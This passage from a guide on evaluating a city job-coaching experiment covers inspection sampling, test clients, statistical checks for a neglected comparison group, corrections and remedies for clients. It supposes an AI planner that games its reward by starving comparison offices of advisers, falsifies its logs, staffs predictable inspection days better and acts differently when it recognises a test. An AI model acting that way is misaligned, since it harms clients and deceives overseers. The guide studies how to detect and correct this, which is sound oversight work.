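Each test client takes an appointment that a real client could have used, so the city should pay for the extra adviser time. Most test clients can test only the first few weeks of support. Advisers may reasonably resent being deceived, so the city should warn them that test clients will come, without saying when. The evaluation office also has to remove test clients from the results. Ten test clients who never take a job, added to a district where 400 of 1,000 clients find work, would lower its rate from 40% to 39.6%.

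### How many visits are enough

Visits and test clients are expensive, so the office will check only a small share of days and appointments. If a share *p* of all possible visits would reveal a breach, and the office makes *n* independent visits, then

chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose one visit in ten would reveal a breach. The probability that 30 visits all find nothing is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.04, so the chance of finding at least one breach is about 96%. Finding rarer breaches takes many more visits.

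| Share of visits that would reveal a breach | Chance of finding one in 10 visits | Chance of finding one in 30 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 149 |

A clean record therefore doesn't prove that there were no breaches. If 30 visits find none, it is still quite possible that breaches occur on 5% of days, and even a rate of 9% would be hard to rule out.

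The formula also assumes that each visit is an independent random draw from all the offices and days. Suppose the planner neglects 2 of the 20 comparison offices every day, and an inspector picks 6 offices at random and visits each five times. Those 30 visits have only a 52% chance of including a neglected office. Visiting each of the 20 offices once would be certain to find the problem, with ten fewer visits. If every office is instead short of staff on one day in ten, the choice of day matters more than the choice of office. The evaluation office won't know in advance which pattern applies, so it should visit every office at least once and choose the dates at random.

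The office would also do better to make many of its visits in the first two months, because clients go without help until somebody notices a breach. If it makes one visit a week and one in ten would reveal a breach, it will wait ten weeks on average for the first discovery.

Once the office finds a breach, it still has to check whether the cause was ordinary absence, since advisers also fall ill in well-run offices. It can do this by comparing visits to the comparison offices with visits to the coaching offices. If 3 of 30 visits to each group find too few advisers, ordinary absence is the likely explanation. If 6 of 30 visits to comparison offices find too few and none of the 30 visits to coaching offices does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Six breaches would all fall in the same group by chance only about once in 40 times.

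### How checks fail

Predictable visits, such as when an inspector always comes on a Tuesday or reserves a desk through the planner's booking system, give the planner time to staff the office properly for the day. If the planner can foresee half of 30 visits, only the other 15 are useful, and the chance of finding a breach that would show up on one day in ten drops from 96% to 79%. A system that adjusts rosters to avoid bad reports could learn to staff Tuesdays better without any plan to deceive.

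Records kept by the party under examination can be unreliable. In the 1970s, researchers at the New York City Rand Institute studied eight years of robberies on the city's subway, during which the police presence almost tripled, and found that the extra officers deterred robbery. Larson and Cahn's review recounts that police employees were later found to have falsified much of the data while compiling it. A reanalysis still found a deterrent effect, but a smaller one. Kelling and colleagues had already had the same worry about police records, so they surveyed 1,200 households about crimes against them to avoid depending on the department's figures.

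Records of the service provided are as open to manipulation as records of results. Studies of police patrol often used a car's mileage to measure how much its officers patrolled, but the review warns that such measures are "easily subverted". Researchers in Nashville instead fitted tachographs, which record a vehicle's movement, and confirmed that patrol had risen to about four times its normal level. A door counter or a phone company's call log might provide a similar check on a job-support office, if the planner cannot edit it.

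**A group average can hide a few neglected offices.** Suppose 18 comparison offices give clients the usual 4 hours of help and 2 offices give only 2. The average is 3.8 hours, a fall of 5%, which an evaluator could dismiss as noise. But clients at those two offices have lost half their help. If that lowers the job-finding rate there by 10 points, the comparison group's rate falls by 1 point, and a true effect of 2 points appears as 3. Each week, the evaluator should check the offices giving the least help as well as the average.

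The same thing can happen among the clients of one office. Larson and Cahn's review criticises police studies for averaging response times over urgent and routine calls, because a slow response to the few urgent calls can be catastrophic. An office could likewise keep its average wait short by seeing the easiest clients at once and leaving people with serious health problems until last. Waiting times should therefore be reported separately for each type of client.

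### When to restore services at once

In Kansas City, researchers reviewed crime figures every week, and the department had agreed to suspend the experiment if crime rose noticeably in a reactive beat. That never happened. The experiment was suspended in August 1972 because monitors were also checking whether officers followed the plan, and they found three problems within a month. A city that relied on a fall in employment to reveal such problems would wait even longer than one that relied on crime figures.

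The Kansas City agreement was also vague about how large a rise was "noticeable". When the planner has a stake in the result, the city should set numerical triggers before the experiment starts. The triggers below are illustrative.

| What the evaluation office finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| A comparison office turns away eligible clients, or closes without a registered emergency | Service resumes the next working day |
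| Two visits in a row find the same office below its staffing minimum | The missing advisers return within two working days |
| Hours of help per client at one office stay 20% below their past level for four weeks | The city fixes that office's roster and restores the hours within a week |
| The planner's log contradicts a visit or a test client's notes | A city official takes over the office's roster until the log has an explanation |
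| An office's data stop arriving for a week | The evaluation office treats this as a breach and sends an inspector |

These triggers require neither proof that the planner meant to neglect anyone nor a statistically significant result. A client who has waited three weeks instead of one needs an appointment whatever the reason. Some alarms will be false. If illness leaves each office short-staffed on one day in ten, two visits in a row will find the same office short-staffed by chance 1% of the time. One pair of visits to each of the 20 offices has about an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The city loses a few days of an adviser's time to a false alarm, which does much less harm than leaving a neglected office alone.

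The evaluation office should be able to order services restored, and the planner should comply first and object afterwards. Restoring services is a smaller step than suspending the experiment, so the office can act on weaker evidence. But if several offices hit a trigger in the same month, or the planner's logs prove false at more than one of them, the city should suspend the experiment, as Kansas City did, until it knows why.

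Restoration should give an office's clients the service they would have had without the experiment. Clients who missed appointments should get them, but permanently adding advisers beyond that level would distort the result in the same way as a floor set too high. The inspecting office should count the clients affected and record when the shortfall began and ended, since whoever analyses the results will need those dates. It should also return several times over the next two months, on days chosen at random, in case the advisers leave again once the inspector has gone.

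## Test the results and decide what to do with them

Inspectors can find out that a comparison office was short of advisers, but the evaluator needs the employment results to find out how many clients missed a job because of it. Suppose 44% of clients found work in the coaching districts, 37% in the comparison districts and 40% in the 10 outside districts. The measured effect is 7 points. Only 2 of those points come from the coaching, but the evaluator sees the total and has to estimate how much of it the coaching caused.

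Suppose also that job-finding rates vary between districts with a standard deviation of 4 points, rather than the 3 points the city assumed when it designed the experiment. Researchers in statistics, economics and medicine developed the tests below for studies run by people. Nobody has yet tried them on an AI planner.

### Test 1: compare the group with a forecast

Before the experiment, the evaluation office forecasts the comparison districts' job-finding rate under usual services, using past results and the state of the local economy. It should deposit dated copies of the forecast and the code that produced it, because an evaluator who chooses a forecasting method after seeing the results can find one that supports almost any conclusion.

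Suppose the forecast was 40%, with a standard error of 1 point. The comparison group's average has a chance error of its own, 4/√20 = 0.89 points. Then

z = (37 − 40) / √(1² + 0.89²) = −3/1.34 = −2.24

The *z* value is the gap divided by its standard error. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is, by convention, statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. The comparison group therefore did significantly worse than the forecast.

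Neglect is only one possible reason. A recession, an influx of clients who are harder to place, or coached clients taking vacancies would have the same effect. The forecast's standard error may also be too small. If the office estimated it from ten calm years, it is a poor guide to how far a forecast can miss in a turbulent one.

The outside districts help to separate these explanations, since a recession reaches them too.

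| Forecast | Comparison districts | Outside districts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 37% | A recession, or something else that reached everyone |
| 40% | 37% | 40% | Neglect, or vacancies lost to coached clients |
| 40% | 40% | 43% | Neglect hidden by a boom, or a better operator in the outside districts |

In the last row, the forecast test finds nothing wrong, so the evaluator has to use the six-month run-in to tell neglect from a better operator.

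A local shock, such as a factory closing in the comparison districts, would still look like neglect. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) describes adding a second control comparison to deal with this kind of problem. The city could use job seekers who never visit its offices. If they did 2 points worse in the comparison districts than in the outside districts, with no such gap in earlier years, the closure probably explains 2 of the 3 points. This assumes the closure hurt both kinds of job seeker equally.

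### Test 2: compare the group with the outside districts

Suppose the run-in showed no difference between the two operators. The gap between the comparison and outside districts is again 3 points, but there are only 10 outside districts, so the standard error is larger:

standard error = 4 × √(1/20 + 1/10) = 1.55

z = (37 − 40)/1.55 = −1.94

This falls just short of significance, so an evaluator who applied the convention strictly would report no evidence of neglect.

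A true 3-point loss from neglect would produce a significant result only about half the time, so the city has not been especially unlucky. For an 80% chance of detection, the loss would have to be (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.55 = 4.3 points, more than twice the true effect of the coaching.

A clean result should therefore reassure the city only a little. If the city thought there was a 20% chance of neglect on this scale before seeing any results, a clean test would lower that to about 12%, while a significant result would raise it to about 71%.

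The evaluator can make the test more sensitive by comparing each district with its own past results, which removes lasting differences between districts. If that cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 2, the standard error would fall to 0.77 and the same 3-point gap would give a *z* of −3.9.

Another approach is to reverse the burden of proof. An ordinary test assumes there was no neglect until the data show otherwise, so a small experiment passes easily. An equivalence test assumes the neglect was large until the data show it was small. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of methods for comparing trends, notes that an equivalence test is guaranteed to have a high chance of flagging a large problem. But the review adds that such tests give no clear guidance on what to do when they fail to rule the problem out.

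Equivalence tests would usually fail in this city. Suppose the city wants to show that neglect set the comparison group back by less than 1 point. With a standard error of 1.55, the comparison group would have to finish at least 1.55 points *ahead* of the outside districts. If the planner had neglected nobody, that would happen only about 16% of the time, or 36% with the more sensitive comparison. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) found the same problem in real data, where all its tests needed an unrealistically large margin to show that two groups were equivalent.

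Passing the ordinary test is also not enough reason to trust the measured effect. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined the checks economists use to see whether two groups were on similar trends before a policy began. It found that these checks often have little power, and that relying on a passed check can worsen the bias in the final estimate. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found more false positives among simulated studies that had passed. The studies that pass tend to be those in which chance hid the problem, and the same chance error carries over into the estimate.

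The city's case differs slightly because a lucky comparison group also shrinks the measured effect, though not by much. If the city repeated this experiment many times with the same neglect, the runs that passed the test would show an average measured effect of about 6.6 points, barely closer to the true 2. The average gap between the comparison and outside districts in those runs would be only 1.8 points, so the neglect would look milder than it was. The city should publish both figures whether or not the experiment passes.

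### Test 3: look at outcomes that coaching cannot change

If the coaching appears to improve an outcome it could not affect, some other difference between the groups must be responsible. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a *negative control outcome*. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which older people who had a flu vaccine went to hospital less often than those who did not. The difference was about as large before the flu season as during it. A vaccine can't prevent much flu when hardly anyone has it, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

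Suppose the advisers in the job-support offices also help people apply for disability benefits, which the coaching scheme does not cover. In a normal half-year, 70% of applicants submit complete forms within a month. During the experiment, the figure is 70% in the coaching districts and 61% in the comparison districts. Coaching can't explain the 9-point gap, but a shortage of advisers could. The rate in the outside districts shows which group changed. If it is 70%, the comparison offices have got worse. If it is also 61%, something has lowered the rate more widely, and extra staff may have protected the coaching districts from it.

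*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a good negative control outcome: the treatment must not affect it, and it must be open to the same bias as the main outcome. Either condition could fail here. Coaching might make clients more confident with forms of every kind. Or the planner might cut employment interviews while leaving the benefits desk fully staffed, and the test would then detect nothing. That possibility is a good reason to keep these outcomes on the sealed list.

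The evaluator should record in advance why each outcome meets both conditions. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which gave a reason for expecting the bias to be shared. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* recommends choosing an outcome on which the treatment has already been shown to have a negligible effect, but notes that this is hard with a new treatment. It is also hard with a new coaching scheme.

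A small or absent gap can also mislead. Bots and colleagues point out that there may be too little data, or that two biases may cancel each other. For example, neglect might slow the processing of forms but also discourage people with complicated cases from applying.

A 9-point fall in completed forms also doesn't mean a 9-point fall in employment. Statisticians can use a negative control to correct the main estimate, but only with further assumptions. One method assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, which is implausible for job coaching. The city would do better to treat this test as a warning and measure the damage some other way.

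### Test 4: look for jumps when services changed

The evaluator can check how outcomes changed around the dates in the register of service changes. If the planner cut interviews at the comparison offices in week 12, clients there should start to find work more slowly soon afterwards, while clients elsewhere should not.

The share of clients in work after six months is a poor measure for finding when the service changed. Someone who applied in week 1 received 11 weeks of the old service and 15 of the new, so the fall would be spread over many weeks of applicants. The evaluator should instead measure the share of clients still looking for work who find it each week. At a steady pace, a weekly rate of about 1.95% leads to 40% finding work within 26 weeks, and a rate of about 1.76% leads to 37%.

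Suppose 16,000 clients of the 20 comparison offices are looking for work at any time. At those rates, about 2,490 would find jobs in the eight weeks before the change and 2,250 in the eight weeks after. The difference is more than three times its chance error, so this test can be more sensitive than either of the first two. Because it compares each office with itself, lasting differences between districts do not affect the result. If the change affected only two offices, though, the difference would be about as large as its chance error, and the evaluator would probably miss it.

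The test also misses slow decline. If a planner removes an hour of advising here and there each week, there is no sudden jump on any date. Cause and effect are also sometimes reversed. A planner might change the booking system because clients had already begun to find fewer jobs.

If four tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm when there has been no neglect is about 19%. The evaluator should therefore recheck the service records after a single borderline result. Several tests pointing the same way are much stronger evidence of neglect.

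### What formal tests for interference can detect

Statisticians have also developed formal tests for interference between units, such as people or districts. Most start from an idea of the statistician Ronald Fisher. If coaching had no effect of any kind, every district would have had the same result whichever districts were randomly chosen for coaching. A computer can therefore repeat the random draw thousands of times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears between the coached and uncoached districts.

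Redrawing the lots for every district does not directly test for interference alone. Coaching may well help the districts that receive it, so nobody knows how a coached district would have done without it. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, avoid this problem by choosing some "focal" units, keeping their treatment fixed and redrawing the lots only for the others. If there is no interference, the redraw leaves the focal units' results unchanged.

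In the city's design, each of the ten groups has two coaching districts, two comparison districts and one outside district. In each group, the evaluator randomly picks one of the four coaching and comparison districts as the focal district and holds its status fixed. The other three can then be arranged in three ways, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible draws across the ten groups. The evaluator then tests whether focal districts with many coached neighbours do worse than those with few. If they do 3 points worse, and 1,200 of the 59,049 draws would give a gap at least that large, the *p*-value is 0.02.

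The test needs a lottery whose rules the evaluator knows and a map of which districts share a job market. A poor map makes real spillovers easier to miss. Ten focal districts are also very few. In simulations with 40 focal units, *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) detected the smallest spillover in roughly a quarter of runs, one twice as large in 51–58%, and one four times as large in 94%.

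A worse problem for this city is that the test can't distinguish uniform neglect of the comparison districts from a larger benefit of coaching. If the planner takes 3 points from every comparison district, each loses the same amount however many of its neighbours get coaching, so the test can't detect the loss by redrawing the neighbours' lots.

Another approach, proposed in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017), is to run two lotteries at once, one among individuals in part of the population and one among whole clusters in another part, and compare the two estimates. If coaching only moved jobs between clients in the same district, the lottery among individuals would show a gain and the lottery among districts would show almost none. But if the planner neglected everyone without coaching under both lotteries, the two estimates could still agree.

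Even a better test would miss some problems. In *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models*, Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) consider models that summarise everyone else's treatment in a simple form, such as the share of a person's neighbours who received it. They prove that, for any test of whether such a model is right, the worst-case rates of false alarms and missed problems add up to 100%. An evaluator could do as well without any data by raising an alarm at random 5% of the time, which would miss 95% of real problems. More data does not help, because some departures from the model always remain undetectable.

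The result concerns the worst case, so these tests are still useful. Gao and colleagues give one that becomes reliable with enough data, provided the interference comes from people responding to the average of their neighbours. The evaluator has to justify that kind of assumption from knowledge of the job market, since the experiment's data can't establish it.

### When substitute comparisons agree with randomised ones

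If the comparison group fails these tests, the evaluator needs a replacement. The outside districts are the best candidate because the city chose them by lot. A city without such districts would have to use a forecast or offices in another city. Researchers have spent forty years checking how well such substitutes work, usually by replacing the control group in a good randomised experiment with people from another source and seeing whether the result changes.

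The best-known check also concerned job support. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to a year of work training. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the programme raised men's annual earnings by about $886 in a randomised experiment. The economist Robert LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. His estimates varied widely, and many showed large losses from the training. The survey groups were a poor match from the start, since men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the surveys.

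Later researchers got much closer to the experimental result by using only survey members who resembled the trainees. Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that a range of modern methods gave similar answers once the groups overlapped in this way. But the methods mostly failed a placebo test, in which Imbens and Xu estimated the "effect" of the training on earnings from before it began. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may all miss the same difference between the groups.

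Comparisons over time have done better. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 checks of studies that follow a treated and an untreated group before and after a policy starts. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, and all but one of the individual estimates were within 0.10 of the benchmark.

That is encouraging, but coaching has a small effect. If those are standard deviations across individuals, 0.10 is about 5 percentage points when 40% of people find work. An error that a schools researcher might ignore could therefore be larger than the entire effect of the coaching.

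A substitute control group works best when it resembles the treated group, when several earlier results are available for both, and when a placebo test shows no effect. Some policies leave no suitable substitute. *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) describes an American programme for the worst-performing schools in its area, which left no similar schools for comparison. A planner that chose the weakest offices for its policy would create the same problem.

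### Correct the estimate or give a range

The city can now replace the damaged comparison group with the outside districts, then subtract whatever the extra advisers added in the coaching districts.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 44 − 37 | 7 points | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| Against the outside districts | 44 − 40 | 4 points | 1.0 to 7.0 |
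| With the extra staff removed, if they added exactly 2 points | 44 − 40 − 2 | 2 points | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| With the extra staff removed, if they added 1 to 3 points | 44 − 40 − 3 to 44 − 40 − 1 | 1 to 3 points | −2.0 to 6.0 |

The reported estimate has the narrowest range, and the true effect of 2 points lies outside it. Each correction moves the estimate closer to the truth, but the corrected range includes zero, so the city can no longer be sure that the coaching works.

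The staff correction is the least certain step. Rosters show how many hours the planner moved, but not what those hours achieved. The city could estimate that from earlier staffing changes, but managers may have sent extra advisers to offices that were already struggling, which would make the estimate too low. A small lottery that gave some offices extra hours without coaching would be more reliable. Even then, subtracting 2 points assumes that extra hours have the same effect with or without coaching. If coaching works only in well-staffed offices, it has no single effect, and the city should report its effect at each staffing level.

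Coached clients may also have taken vacancies in the outside districts. If so, the 40% result there is too low and the corrected effect of 4 points is too high. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) addresses a related problem by deriving upper and lower limits for direct and spillover effects, because under interference more than one value is consistent with the data. The city can calculate a similar range with simple subtraction. If coached clients lowered the outside districts' result by 0 to 1 point, the corrected effect before the staff adjustment is 3 to 4 points.

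If an evaluator drops only the neglected offices, the remaining ones are no longer a random selection, because the planner chose which offices to neglect. It is safer to drop all five districts in any group that contains a neglected office. This has the same limits as dropping matched pairs in the Mexican experiment, and it does not help if every group contains a neglected office.

### Accept, report a range, repeat or discard

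The city should write its decision rules before the experiment, when nobody knows which result they will favour. It has four main options.

| Decision | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|
| Accept the result | Visits and records show that the comparison offices met their floor, the tests are clean, and no plausible correction would change what the city does |
| Report a range | Services fell short, but the city can put limits on how much this changed the result |
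| Repeat under another operator | The range includes values that would justify expansion and values that would not, and the policy is important enough to test again |
| Discard the result | Nobody can establish what the comparison group received, or someone interfered with the draw |

Passing the outcome tests is not enough to accept a result, because the tests often miss 3 points of neglect. Acceptance must rest mainly on direct evidence about the services. A failed test doesn't always make a result unusable. If the city would expand any scheme that adds at least half a point, and the whole corrected range lies above 1 point, it can expand the scheme and publish the range.

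Suppose the city in the example expands schemes that show an effect of at least 5 points. The reported effect of 7 points meets that threshold, but the corrected estimates of 4 and 2 do not, so the neglect would have changed the decision. The city should not expand the coaching on this evidence. It can end the scheme or test it again.

A second test needs a different operator for both groups, or at least a planner that gains nothing from the measured effect. The city would also need about 63 districts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, but it has only 50 in total. If comparing each district with its own past halved the standard deviation, 16 in each group would be enough. Without this improvement, repeating the old design would probably produce another disputed result.

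The new result may differ from the first for reasons other than neglect. *Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) explains why two randomised trials of the same question can disagree. One reason is that taking part in a trial can itself change people's outcomes, apart from the treatment. A new operator might also coach better or worse. So if the second experiment finds 2 points where the first found 7, the difference is consistent with neglect but doesn't prove it.

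Medical reviewers provide a precedent for discarding results. *The effectiveness of clinical guideline implementation strategies in oncology*, a review of ways to get cancer guidelines into practice, rated one study's risk of bias as "critical", which means the study is too flawed to offer useful evidence and reviewers should leave it out when they combine results. The city should still publish what happened in a discarded experiment. It should also limit the number of repeats, because each one gives a useless scheme another chance to look good by luck. If spoiling an experiment always led to a repeat, a planner that predicted a poor result could gain by spoiling it.

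### Make good the help that clients lost

With 1,000 clients in each of the 20 comparison districts, a 3-point fall means that about 600 people who would otherwise have found work did not. Nobody can identify them among the roughly 12,600 clients who still had no job after six months. Fewer than one in twenty of those clients would have had a job under usual services, so almost none could prove that neglect had kept them out of work if the city required it.

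The city should therefore offer to make up the missed hours of help for everyone who received less than the service floor promised, including people who have since left the register. They have a claim to this help whether or not the coaching works. The city should also reverse any penalty caused by the neglect, such as a benefit cut for missing an appointment that the office kept postponing.

This could be expensive. Suppose neglect halved the usual 4 hours of help, and the city owes 2 hours to each of the 12,600 clients still out of work, or 25,200 hours in total. If an adviser has 21 hours a week for clients, as in a normally staffed office, the city needs about 46 extra advisers for half a year. It should pay for them from the experiment's budget or from new money, because borrowing them from other offices would repeat the original problem there.

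Clients should get the extra help without waiting for the analysis to finish, even though the help will affect the results. Those who receive it may find work later, which would make the comparison group look better off than it was. The evaluator can keep the original six-month result for everyone, record who received the extra help and when, and report later outcomes separately. The city should also write to the clients to explain what went wrong. The news may discourage some of them, and the city has to accept the harm this does to the experiment.

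### When there is proof of neglect but not of intent

Rosters and visits may prove that the planner degraded the comparison offices but not show why. It may have done so deliberately to exploit its reward, or neglected them gradually through small weekly changes.

Most of the city's response is the same whether or not the planner meant to degrade the comparison offices. The city should restore clients' appointments, correct the estimate, and take control of those offices away from the planner until someone has fixed the cause. Its contract with the planner's developer can tie repayment and the cost of extra help to a breach of the floor, without requiring proof of motive. If the city had to prove motive, a developer could avoid paying by making its system's reasons hard to trace.

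If test clients have shown that the planner's logs are false, the city has evidence of concealment and should lean towards discarding the result. It should also check the planner's other work, including its records from the coaching districts.

To investigate the cause directly, the city could also run a copy of the planner in a simulation of the 40 districts, first with the original reward and then with one that does not depend on the comparison group. If the copy takes advisers from the comparison offices only under the original reward, the reward is the likely cause. If it takes them under both, the cause may be something else, such as a scheduling rule that sends experienced staff to the busiest offices. Good behaviour in the simulation is only weak evidence, because the simulation may leave out whatever mattered in practice, and a capable system might recognise it as a test and behave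 better than usual.

If the reward was the cause, the city shares the blame with the developer, because officials rewarded the planner for a large measured effect and also let it write the comparison offices' rosters. Those decisions created an incentive to degrade the control group, and a replacement planner would have the same incentive.
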